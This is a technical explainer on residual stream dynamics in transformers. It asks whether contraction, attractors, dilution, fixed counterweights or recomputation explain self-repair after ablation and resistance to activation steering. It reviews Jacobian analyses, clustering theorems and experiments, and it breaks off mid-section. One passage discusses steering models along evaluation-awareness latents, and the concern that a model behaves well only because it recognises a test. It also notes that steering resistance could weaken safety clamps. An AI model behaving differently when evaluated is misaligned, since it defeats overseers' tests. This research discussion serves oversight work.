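# Do residual stream dynamics explain self-repair and steering resistance in language models?

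## What is the residual stream, and what behaviour needs explaining?

The residual stream is the vector, or list of numbers, that a transformer (the kind of neural network behind today's language models) keeps for each position in a text. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it, and the model predicts the next word from the final sum. Researchers can interfere with a running model by deleting the output of one part or adding a vector of their own, but the model's behaviour often changes surprisingly little. One proposed reason is that the layers pull disturbed activations, the numbers inside a running model, back towards their usual values. Researchers who study residual stream dynamics treat the passage through the layers as a path through space and ask whether any such pull exists.

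### From tokens to logits

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of fixed length, the embedding: 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. That vector is where the stream at that position begins. A stack of layers follows, and each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from the streams of earlier tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write the step from layer i to the next like this, with x(i) for the stream that enters layer i:

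x′(i) = x(i) + Attention(x(i))

x(i+1) = x′(i) + MLP(x′(i))

In one line, x(i+1) = x(i) + c(i), where the layer contribution c(i) is the sum of the two blocks' outputs.

The name "residual stream" comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and, at any depth, is the sum of the embedding and every earlier layer's output. So whatever one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

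Each block receives a normalised copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation; RMSNorm, common in newer models, divides by their root mean square. A block therefore responds to the stream's direction and hardly at all to its length. Suppose someone adds a vector of length 10 to a stream of length 100. The next block receives a disturbance about a tenth the size of the stream. If the stream has grown to length 400 some layers later, the same vector is a fortieth of its size, although no layer has removed any of it. Deleting a component can instead shorten the stream, so that normalisation scales up everything that is left. Both effects look like resistance or repair, even though no layer has reacted to the change.

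After the last layer comes one more normalisation and then a multiplication by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W · Norm(x(final))

A logit is a raw score for one candidate token. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total of the results to give probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum, researchers can split any logit into one share per component if they hold the last normalisation fixed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call a component's share of the correct token's logit its direct effect. A forward pass is the whole run from embeddings to logits. To write text, the model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs another pass.

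### Taking a part out

Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative to see what changes. The component might be a whole layer, an MLP, or a single attention head (one of the units that work in parallel inside an attention block). The choice of replacement matters, and *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) helps show why by splitting a head's output into its average over a reference set of texts and the variation due to the present input.

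Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which removes both its average and its variation across inputs. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, which removes only the variation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes this average over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Resample ablation replaces the output with the same component's output on another, randomly drawn text, so the variation remains but comes from the wrong input.

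Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zero, which may be far from its usual output. The later layers were trained on streams that contain the usual output, so a large effect can mean either that the head carried important information or just that the later layers received a vector unlike any in training. Resampling avoids most of that problem because the replacement is an output the head produced on other text, but it gives the model false information. To ask a narrower question, researchers choose the other text by hand. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes this as activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ as little as possible but require different answers, then copies a component's activation from one run into the other.

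The choice of replacement matters more than usual for a theory about the stream returning to normal, because the three replacements shift the stream by different amounts and in different directions, and only some of them put it in an abnormal state.

### Putting a vector in

Activation steering adds a chosen vector v to the stream at some layer while the model runs:

h → h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at that layer, and α sets the steering strength. The model's weights don't change. Most of the work is in finding v, which usually comes from one of two sources.

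One way to find a direction is to take a difference of means. As *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes it, the researcher collects prompts that show the unwanted behaviour and prompts that show the wanted one, records the activations at one layer for both sets, and subtracts the unwanted set's average from the wanted set's. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built a direction for "being the assistant" this way. They took the average activation when a chat model answers as itself and subtracted the average when it plays characters such as a ghost, a bard or a pirate.

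The other source is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. *CircuitSteer* (2026) gives the motive for it: a model represents more concepts than its stream has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and a single coordinate has no single meaning. An SAE is a separate small network that researchers train to rebuild h from a much larger dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Its encoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)

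where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and its decoder adds up the directions that remain active:

ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each entry of z is called a latent, or feature, and d is its direction in the stream. To steer with a latent, researchers use its direction as v, as in *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026). *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compares steering vectors from SAEs with those from differences of means. A difference of means starts from a behaviour the researcher has already chosen, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary from the model's activations alone, and a person or, often, another language model must then interpret each direction. Those labels can be wrong, so it may be unclear what a steered model is resisting.

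### Three things that models do

Rushing and Nanda illustrate the first behaviour, self-repair, with a numerical example. An attention head has a direct effect of 0.5 logits on the correct token. If we replace its output with one from an unrelated text, whose direct effect will be close to zero, the logit should fall by about 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is the 0.3 that the rest of the model has made up.

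A case from McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, shows the second. They asked Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from Meta, to explain how to calculate probability, while steering it with an SAE latent for positions of the human body. The answer began with standing, sitting and lying down. Then came "Wait, I made a mistake!" and a mostly sensible explanation of probability, with the steering still switched on. (A stray mention of Snell's law, from optics, suggests that the vector had not lost all its force.)

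The third behaviour is the gradual loss of an assigned persona. After the initial training on text, developers train chat models to act as a helpful assistant by default. A user or company can assign a different persona in a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned models personas such as the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, then gave them a long series of ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. Over the conversation, the answers come to resemble those of the same model with no persona, even though the instruction to be Lestat remains in the input.

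### Layers, tokens and turns

"The model returned to normal" describes all three cases, but the returns happen along different axes.

A return across layers happens within a single forward pass. Something disturbs the stream at layer 10, say, and by layer 30 the stream is close to where it would have been without the disturbance. To check for this, researchers run the same input with and without the disturbance and compare the two streams at each layer. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracks the angle between them, the ratio of their lengths, and how much of the difference still points along the injected vector. The angle alone can mislead, because it shrinks whenever the stream grows while the disturbance stays the same size.

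A return across generated tokens spans many forward passes. Each new token starts a fresh stream from its own embedding, but the model can still draw on the text so far and, through its attention blocks, on the activations at earlier positions. The probability example is a return of this kind. McKenzie and colleagues added their vector at layer 33 for every token the model generated, so the push at that layer was as strong after the apology as before it. The text of the answer cannot show whether later layers removed more of the vector after the apology. The off-topic opening does show that those layers had not fully cancelled the vector at that point, since the model would otherwise have had nothing to apologise for.

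Even more changes between conversation turns, because the user writes something new and the software around the model assembles the next input. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated an always-on agent named Paul, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, that began to refer to Paul as somebody else. The software had supplied Paul's persona instructions when a session started but left them out whenever the session resumed, while keeping the conversation history. When Fraile Navarro recreated these conditions, agents often answered that they were Claude. The most obvious cause of this apparent return to a default character is the missing instructions, and explaining their effect doesn't require a theory about the model's layers.

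So evidence about one axis is not, by itself, evidence about another. A model could cancel small disturbances within a few layers and still lose its persona over a hundred turns, or keep its persona without cancelling those disturbances.

### The proposed explanation

The proposal is that the layers of a trained model move disturbed activations back towards the normal range, as a dynamical system returns to an attractor, a state that nearby states move towards. If so, the effects of ablation, steering vectors and assigned personas would all fade for the same reason.

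*Detecting the Disturbance* states the layer version outright: "the network actively attenuates perturbations over subsequent layers." The update rule shows what this requires. Let δ be the disturbance when the stream enters layer i. When it leaves, the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed streams is

δ + [c(x + δ) − c(x)]

where c is the contribution of layer i as a function of its input. The δ at the front passes straight through. The gap can shrink only if the term in brackets points at least partly against δ, which is to say that the layer has to change its output, in response to the disturbance, in a direction that undoes it. A general pull would need this to hold for many kinds of disturbance and many inputs. If it held only for a few components that happen to have a backup, "attractor" would be a grand name for some spare parts.

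Which explanation is true affects how to interpret ablation experiments. Researchers use ablation to find which parts of a model a task depends on, and self-repair makes a part look less important than it is in the intact model. Li and Subramani, for example, measure how necessary a set of components is by comparing the accuracy lost from ablating it with the accuracy lost from ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. A general pull back to normal would reduce both losses, so some of the error would cancel in the comparison. A backup specific to one component would reduce only the loss from ablating that component, so the comparison would understate its importance.

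Safety work relies on steering in a similar way. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that, before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released, Anthropic's researchers steered the model along SAE latents related to evaluations, as part of studying its awareness of being tested. Researchers worry that a model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that using the steering results to assess this worry assumes that steering changed the model's awareness and that this change then affected its behaviour. If later layers restore what the steering vector suppressed, good behaviour under steering is only weak evidence that the model behaves well when it doesn't recognise a test.

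Lu and colleagues use steering as a safeguard. They hold a chat model's activations within a set range along their assistant direction to keep it from drifting into harmful behaviour. Resistance could weaken this safeguard, but it could also protect a model against someone who steers it towards harm. McKenzie and colleagues see both possibilities, because on their account a model cannot distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering. The remedy for unwanted resistance depends on whether it occurs across layers, within an answer or across turns. If later layers cancel the steering, a stronger vector or steering at several depths might help. If the model recovers partway through an answer, testers have to read to the end, because the effect may appear only in the first few sentences. For an agent like Paul, the fix is to resend the instructions on every turn.

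## What would contraction or an attractor mean in a stack of layers?

The gap that a disturbance δ leaves after one layer, δ + [c(x + δ) − c(x)], is easier to study when δ is small. The bracket is then close to Rδ, where R is a matrix of slopes: each entry gives the rate at which one number in the layer contribution c changes as one number in the stream x changes. The Jacobian of the whole layer is then

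J = I + R

with the identity matrix I standing for the part of the stream that passes straight through. The outgoing gap is Jδ, and its squared length multiplies out to

|Jδ|² = |δ|² + 2δᵀRδ + |Rδ|²

The middle term is negative when the layer's response, Rδ, points against the disturbance. The last term is never negative, so whatever the layer writes in response adds length unless the middle term outweighs it. The disturbance shrinks only if

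2δᵀRδ < −|Rδ|²

A layer can oppose the disturbance and still fail this condition. Its response has one part that removes a fraction a of the disturbance δ and another part at right angles to δ, b times as long as δ. The condition is then (1 − a)² + b² < 1. If a layer removes a tenth of the disturbance, the part at right angles must be shorter than about 0.44 times δ's length, or the two runs end up further apart. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to δ, so a layer that responds in a random direction pushes the runs apart.

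Trained models do contain some opposition of the right kind. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) defines an MLP's local damping along a direction u of length 1 as −uᵀRu, counting only the MLP's part of R. It traces much of this damping to a property of the gated MLPs that many open models use. Each neuron multiplies a reading of the stream by a gate, and a closed gate passes a small negative multiple of the reading instead of zero. A neuron that writes along the direction it reads then subtracts from what was there. This explains much of the opposition between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues reported, but it is hardly selective. In the nine models where Dam and Gopalakrishnan found such cancellation, the next layer damped the previous layer's output only 1.11 to 1.26 times as strongly as a random vector of the same length. Such damping weakens ordinary information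 along with disturbances. The damping measure also covers only the middle term of the formula, so a positive value doesn't establish that the gap shrank.

### Stretching over one layer and over many

A single J can shrink some disturbances and stretch others, and its singular values give the range. The outputs Jδ for all vectors δ of length 1 form an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of its half-axes. If the largest singular value is below 1, the layer shrinks every small disturbance.

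An eigenvector is a direction that J only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Eigenvalues therefore determine what happens in the long run when the same J is applied repeatedly, but a disturbance can grow at first even when they imply that it eventually shrinks. For example, both eigenvalues of the matrix with rows (0.5, 3) and (0, 0.5) are 0.5, so repeated application shrinks every disturbance toward zero. But the first step turns the disturbance (0, 1) into (3, 0.5), which is about three times as long, and it takes five steps to become shorter than it started. If this matrix is followed by its transpose, with rows (0.5, 0) and (3, 0.5), the largest eigenvalue of their product is about 9.5, although each matrix alone has only the eigenvalue 0.5.

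Matrices that behave like this are called non-normal, and *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) found R to be non-normal at every layer of the models it studied. Eigenvalues also describe what happens when the same matrix is applied repeatedly, but each transformer layer has its own weights. An eigenvalue below 1 at one layer is therefore poor evidence of a pull.

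For a passage through T layers, what matters is the product of the Jacobians along the way, P = J(T) … J(2)J(1). Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, define the finite-time Lyapunov exponents from its singular values s₁, s₂ and so on:

χₖ = (1/T) · ln sₖ

An exponent of zero means the disturbance has the same length at the end as at the start. An exponent of −0.105, the logarithm of 0.9, means it shrinks by a tenth per layer on average. The classical Lyapunov exponent is the limit as T goes to infinity. Ostrow and colleagues point out that a network with finitely many layers has no such limit.

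Papers often report only the largest exponent, which describes the direction, out of several thousand, in which disturbances grow most or shrink least. It can be positive even when most disturbances shrink, so learning what happens to a particular steering vector requires following that vector. Steering vectors and ablations are often too large for the Jacobian to be accurate, so the safest method is to compare two full runs, one with the intervention and one without.

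### Contraction, attractors and looser relatives

A map F is a contraction if some factor k below 1 satisfies |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ k|x − y| for every pair of states. If every layer of a language model were a contraction, the model would lose differences it needs to tell prompts apart. For example, "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" produce nearby states (counting the streams at all positions together as one state), and each layer would bring them closer together. At k = 0.9, the difference between any two inputs of equal length would shrink to about 3% or less of its original size after 32 layers.

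The attractor proposal makes sense only if layers selectively shrink the differences that don't matter and keep the ones that do. This makes it harder to test, because a researcher who finds that random vectors fade must also show that equally large differences between real inputs survive.

In the textbook sense, an attractor is a state, or set of states, that trajectories from all nearby starting points approach as the same map is applied infinitely many times. Its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, gives two reasons why a stack of layers doesn't fit this definition. The stack has only between 6 and about 100 steps, and the map changes at every step. Layer 13 may therefore change a state that layer 12 would leave alone.

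The term "attractor" fits better across generated tokens than across layers. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, distinguish a "vertical" trajectory, which follows one token through the layers, from a "horizontal" one, which follows the newest token from one generation step to the next. Only the horizontal trajectory has the same network acting at each step. Farid treats the loops in which GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, repeats a phrase indefinitely as attractors in the horizontal trajectory. Even in these loops, the context gets longer with each token, so the full state never recurs, and the claim is about the most recent part of the text.

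Several weaker ideas still apply to layers, and they are easy to confuse. The most useful is that the disturbed run approaches the undisturbed run on the same input. This requires no fixed endpoint, and researchers can check it layer by layer. A weaker possibility is that the stream returns to the region that ordinary text produces, but to a point that corresponds to some other text. The activations would look normal again, but the answer would still be wrong.

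"Basin" can also mean a region where later layers respond little to small changes, surrounded by a boundary where they respond a lot. Farid cites work by Storm and colleagues on simple image-classifier-style networks, in which ridges of large finite-time exponents separate one class of inputs from another. Inside such a region, a disturbance can reach the last layer at full size without affecting the output. Finally, a metastable state holds a trajectory for a long time before it moves on, and 32 layers may be too few to distinguish such a state from an attractor.

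### What the clustering theorems prove

One branch of theory does prove that transformers have attractors, for a much simplified transformer. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat each token as a particle on a sphere, which is a stand-in for normalisation, and treat depth as continuous time. Each particle drifts towards a weighted average of all the particles:

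dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ [ (1/Zᵢ) · Σⱼ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) xⱼ ]

The inner product ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ measures how closely the directions of two tokens match, and β sets how strongly attention favours closer matches. Zᵢ makes the attention weights sum to 1, and Pᵢ removes any motion that would take the token off the sphere.

All the tokens converge to a single point in three or more dimensions, for any β ≥ 0 and almost any starting arrangement. Rigollet (2025) sketches the reason in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*. As the tokens move, they increase an energy that is higher the more they align, so every trajectory settles at a stationary arrangement. Unless all the tokens are at the same point, a stationary arrangement has a direction in which the energy still increases, and almost no starting arrangements settle at one of this kind.

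The collapse can be extremely slow. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues proved in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) that tokens can stay near several separate clusters for an exponentially long time before merging. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) extends this work to models in which each token attends only to earlier ones, as in a chatbot. In one simulation, 200 tokens had formed seven clusters by time 150, and the clusters had hardly moved by time 500. In a real stack, the tokens might still be in separate clusters at the last layer.

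The theorems don't prove that disturbed activations return to normal. They concern the distance between tokens within one run, whereas the attractor proposal concerns the distance between two runs. In the simplified model, rotating every token by the same angle at the start rotates the final cluster by exactly that angle, because the equation has no preferred direction. The tokens still converge on one another, but nothing undoes the rotation. Adding a steering vector at every position similarly shifts all the tokens together. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, likewise conclude that the initial tokens determine where the clusters form, so moving those tokens can move the clusters.

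Real models also break most of the theorems' assumptions. The main theorems use one attention head, no MLPs, unlimited depth, and the same weights at every depth (in the simplest case, identity matrices). They place normalisation after each update, while most current models normalise only the input to each block. Rigollet compares the two placements in a version where every pair of tokens starts equally far apart. The remaining misalignment shrinks like e^(−2t) with normalisation after the update, but only like 1/t² with normalisation of the input, because the stream vector keeps getting longer and each update turns it less.

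Skip connections, which carry the stream past each block unchanged, make a large difference too. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) reviews a 2021 proof by Dong and colleagues that attention without skip connections or MLPs makes tokens alike at a doubly exponential rate. Dong and colleagues also identify skip connections and MLPs as counteracting this collapse. Later work described in the review shows that attention with LayerNorm can also settle into states where the tokens stay varied.

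MLPs are the least understood part. Álvarez-López (2026), in *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, models them as an outside force that changes where tokens can come to rest. As of September 2026, *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* identified no earlier work that quantified their effect relative to attention's.

The best match between theory and practice is ALBERT, an older model that reuses one set of weights at every layer. Geshkovski and colleagues fed it a paragraph from Wikipedia and found the tokens increasingly aligned by layer 24, and more so when they ran the layer 48 times. Trained GPT-2 does not show the steady convergence towards a single point that the theorems describe. Farid measured the average alignment of its tokens on 20 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random weights, the average rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the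 twelve layers, roughly as the theory predicts. With trained weights, it began at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) does report directional clusters in GPT-2's later layers, which is compatible with a flat average if there are several clusters.

### Fading without removal

A disturbance can also lose influence because the rest of the stream grows. This dilution can happen without an attractor, since it needs only that growth and the normalisation before each block.

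Figliolia and Millidge (2026) explain in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* why the residual stream grows by default. If a layer's contribution c is at right angles to the stream x, then |x + c|² = |x|² + |c|², so the stream gets longer. Only updates that consistently point against the stream would prevent this growth. To lengthen the stream by 5%, a contribution at right angles has to be about a third as long as the stream, while one that points along the stream has to be only a twentieth as long.

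Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the norm in GPT2-XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, rose by a factor of about 1.045 per layer between layers 5 and 41. Their favoured explanation, offered as a guess, is that overshadowing old information is easier than deleting it. To delete a vector v, a layer must write −v at the right length, but it reads the stream only after normalisation has removed the stream's length. Writing new information 4.5% larger at each layer avoids this problem. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, the norm falls over part of the depth, perhaps because those models can predict the stream's scale well enough to cancel old information.

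To see how growth affects a disturbance, suppose a push has size 10 and the stream has norm 100, so the push starts at 10% of the stream. If the stream grows by 5% per layer, its norm after 20 layers is 100 × 1.05²⁰, or about 265.

| What each layer does to the push | Size after 20 layers | Share of the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 10 | 3.8% |
| Removes a tenth of what remains | 1.2 | 0.5% |
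| Enlarges it by 3% | 18 | 6.8% |

The share falls in every row, including the one where the push nearly doubles. The share's growth rate is the push's exponent minus ln 1.05 (about 0.049), so the share can shrink even when the push's exponent is positive. In the middle row, the share falls by a factor of 22. Dilution by the growing stream accounts for a factor of 2.65, and actual removal of the push accounts for a factor of about 8.2. Readers can't separate these two effects if a study reports only the share. At the stream growth rate measured in GPT2-XL, dilution alone halves the share about every 16 layers.

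In newer models, the residual stream doesn't grow at one steady rate. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that the stream grew rapidly in Llama 3.1 70B, but the size of each layer's contribution relative to the stream dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Much of the first half also tended to write against the stream, while the second half tended to write along it. The 5% example is therefore best read as arithmetic, not as a model of any particular network.

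Figliolia and Millidge built an alternative that stores the stream's direction and length separately. In their comparisons, ordinary models reached norms up to 120 times as large. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists other designs that limit growth, such as normalising each block's output or splitting the stream into several parallel ones. These designs could test fairly directly whether dilution causes most steering resistance. If it does, a model whose stream hardly grows should resist much less.

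Growth also makes active correction harder. A push of size 10 turns a stream of norm 200 half as much as it turns one of norm 100, so with the same weights, a block's response to the push, and hence the block's part of R, is about half as large. Later layers therefore need larger weights to remove the same fraction of a disturbance. A push exactly along the stream doesn't change its direction, so the next block can't respond to it. Fernando and Guitchounts found that R's share of J declines with depth, which fits this weakening of the response as the stream grows.

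### Four accounts of a recovery

Dilution could explain an apparent return to normal, and so could the related rescaling that follows when an ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream. Rescaling seems to be minor in at least one setting, since *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) attributes to it at most 4.5% of the compensation examined.

Ahmad and colleagues argue instead for fixed counterweights. Suppose an attention head adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit, and a later neuron subtracts 0.4 in response to what the head wrote. Delete the head and the neuron's subtraction disappears too, so the logit falls by 0.6, not 1.0. It looks as though the model noticed the damage and repaired 40% of it, when in fact no component did anything new. Ahmad and colleagues write a component's contribution to the answer as

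E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the upstream signal (1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is removed), "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the signal, and γ is a fixed slope. A counterweight has a negative γ. In the example, "own" is 0 and γ is −0.4.

If the neuron writes its opposition along the signal's direction in the stream, R opposes disturbances in that direction, and testing small disturbances there alone can't distinguish the counterweight from a basin. A counterweight acts on only one signal and weakens normal variation in it as much as abnormal variation. Its response is linear, at least within the usual range. A basin should return the stream after disturbances in many directions, unless they push it past the basin's edge.

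The model might also recompute what it lost. For example, a head at layer 15 might copy "Paris" to the end of a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. If a researcher deletes that head's output, the streams at the words "Eiffel Tower" are still intact, so a head at layer 20 can fetch the answer from there. This is self-repair only if the later head writes more because the first copy is missing. If it would have written the same thing anyway, the model had two copies, and the output loses the deleted head's full direct effect. Recomputation should fail if the researcher also corrupts the streams at "Eiffel Tower". Within a single pass, recomputation explains self-repair after ablation better than it explains resistance to steering, because fetching a missing fact doesn't remove an added vector. Over many generated tokens, it becomes more plausible for steering too, since the original question stays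 in the context.

The testable form of the attractor proposal is that the residual stream returns to a basin. If a disturbance is within some limit, later layers bring the stream back towards where it would have been, whatever caused the disturbance.

| Account | Size of the disturbance | Its direction | Identity of the removed part | What recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Stays the same or even grows; only its share of the stream falls | No systematic change | Matters only through the size and depth of its output | The stream's overall direction; the lost or added vector is still lost or still there |
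| Fixed counterweights | Falls by a fixed fraction, for particular signals | Only the opposed signal weakens; the rest carries on | Decisive: the part needs an existing counterweight | Part of the output; the original signal stays missing |
| Recomputation | Falls once a later layer restores the content, if the source is intact | New writing points towards the missing content | Decisive: the same information must exist elsewhere | The output and the relevant information; other parts of the state can stay altered |
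| Return to a basin | Falls for many disturbances below some limit, and not beyond it | The stream moves back from pushes in many directions | Matters little once displacements are equally large | The internal state, and the output as a result |

Recovery in the last column doesn't show that the residual stream recovered, because a large disturbance may remain in the final stream yet barely affect the logits of the few tokens in contention. A correct answer after an ablation is therefore compatible with every row of the table. If the stream came back close to its undisturbed state in absolute distance after many unrelated pushes, that would be much harder to explain without a basin.

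The type of ablation can also help separate the accounts. Zero ablation can move the stream away from its normal region, and a pull towards that region could then counteract the change. A resampled output is already normal, so the pull would do little to correct it and might even settle the stream more firmly on the wrong answer. Recomputation from the intact prompt could still restore the right answer. A counterweight would respond to the change in its own signal, whether or not the resulting stream looked normal.

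## Do trained models shrink or amplify disturbances from layer to layer?

If later layers pull the residual stream back towards its usual path, a stream moved off that path should return to it. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the stream at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, before every attention block and every MLP. They then pooled the recordings from all depths and computed the first two principal components, the two directions along which the recordings vary most. On the plane of these two components, the passages trace similar curves from the first layer to the last.

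Next they laid a grid over the plane, typically of 10 by 10 points. While the model processed the sentence "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that", they replaced the stream at one layer with the vector for a grid point:

x = μ + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two directions, z₁ and z₂ are the grid point's coordinates, and μ is the average of all the recordings. After moves at layers 7, 15 and 23, the stream came back fairly close to its undisturbed path. After moves at layer 0 it behaved erratically and often ended far away, and moves at layer 31 turned out worse still. The failure at layer 31 is weak evidence against a pull, since almost no layers remained to correct anything. The failure at layer 0 is more awkward, because those streams had the whole model ahead of them. (The paper's abstract nonetheless places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers.)

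Two streams with 4,096 dimensions can coincide on the plane and still differ by any amount in the other 4,094 directions. The method also overwrites those directions with averages, so each move erases most of what the stream held about the sentence, and rejoining the curve doesn't show that any of it came back. All 1,000 passages follow roughly the same curve, so a stream could rejoin it while carrying the content of a different passage. The stream is also much shorter at layer 0 than at layer 23, so a jump of the same length disturbs it far more at layer 0. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such jumps may not reflect how a model responds to subtler changes, and they suggest adding noise instead.

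### Small random disturbances

*Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) reports a test of this kind on LLaMA-2-7B, an older Meta model, using noise that is 1% of the stream's size to match the damage that pruning (deleting some of a model's weights) usually causes. Noise added at some layers grows, while noise added at others shrinks, and the stream also turns back towards its undisturbed direction. Layers only a few positions apart in the middle of the model can differ substantially. A single pull that acts at every depth would not produce this variation.

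Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, looked at the effect on the logits instead. The measure is the change in the logits per unit length of disturbance, averaged over 10 random directions:

λ = |f(h + αε) − f(h)| / α, with α = 0.01 · |h|

In this formula, ε is a random vector of length 1 and f is the rest of the model, from that layer to the logits. If the layers passed random disturbances along unchanged, every disturbance would reach the final normalisation at its original length, so λ would be the same wherever the disturbance entered.

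For arithmetic prompts in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, λ fell steadily from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, so passing through those six layers made a disturbance matter about 2.5 times as much. At layer 25, the last one, λ jumped to 1,469. That final step cuts the effect of a random disturbance by a factor of about 3.5, which more than undoes the earlier amplification. If Billa had compared only layers 18 and 25, the model would have seemed to damp disturbances gently throughout.

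### What the layer Jacobians show

Adding random noise tests a few directions at a time, while a layer's Jacobian describes its response to small disturbances in every direction. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In Llama's layers 5 to 19, only 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues had a magnitude above 1. About 98% of all eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which means that the layer rotates a plane of directions while stretching or shrinking it.

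Most eigenvalues in the middle of the model therefore point to shrinkage, but with non-normal matrices they don't settle what happens over several layers. For that, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians together and calculated the effective rank of the product, which is roughly the number of directions that dominate its output. With singular values sᵢ, it is

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = sᵢ² / Σ sⱼ²

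The effective rank was 6.7 for the whole of Llama and 5.9 for Gemma. The paper describes this as a bottleneck in which only about seven of the 4,096 input directions survive.

Effective rank depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values, so it doesn't measure how many disturbances survive. If seven directions grow a thousandfold and the other 4,089 keep their original length, the effective rank is about 7.1, although nothing has shrunk. A model that erases most disturbances can therefore have the same effective rank as one that greatly amplifies a few.

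Another of their experiments suggests that the narrowing comes largely from amplification. They separated each Jacobian into a part that holds its eigenvalues and a non-normal remainder, then varied only the remainder. Removing it raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4. Putting it back narrowed the range of directions again and made the product of the Jacobians several orders of magnitude larger. Replacing the remainder with random numbers of the same overall size gave an effective rank of about 216, so the narrowing depends on structure that the model learned.

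Training creates much of the bottleneck. In OLMo, the effective rank fell from about 326 with random weights to about 42 at the end of pretraining. The true drop is probably larger, because the calculation kept only the 512 largest singular values, which limits how high the 326 figure could be.

The eigenvalues and the experiment on the non-normal part could be misleading because they use Jacobians averaged over the 1,000 passages. Ostrow and colleagues show that the singular values of an average can differ greatly from those of the individual matrices. For example, a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right both preserve every length, but their average is a matrix of zeros, which looks like perfect contraction. Fernando and Guitchounts also ran each layer on one token at a time, so its attention block could attend only to that token. Their Jacobians therefore omit any effect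 a disturbance has by changing where the model attends in a longer text.

They also linked what they call network topology to which coordinates of the stream a layer amplifies. They connected coordinates whose activations rise and fall together, sorted them into communities, and looked for coordinates with connections to several communities. With random weights, no layer of OLMo amplified these bridging coordinates more or less than coordinates connected mostly within one community. After training, 24 of its 32 layers amplified the bridging coordinates more, as did 16 of Llama's 32 layers. In Gemma, 4 of 42 layers amplified them more and 13 amplified them less. The differences are modest, with a median of about a quarter of a standard deviation in OLMo, but they imply that a layer's effect on a nudge depends on both the layer and the coordinates nudged, much as in the noise test.

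### What training does to the stretching

Farid followed the stretching through training, using public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of small models from EleutherAI. Pythia-70M has 6 layers and Pythia-160M has 12. For each layer ℓ, Farid estimated the largest singular value σ of the Jacobian over a whole 16-token context, then subtracted the growth of the stream:

relative exponent = ln σ(ℓ) − ln(|x(ℓ+1)| / |x(ℓ)|)

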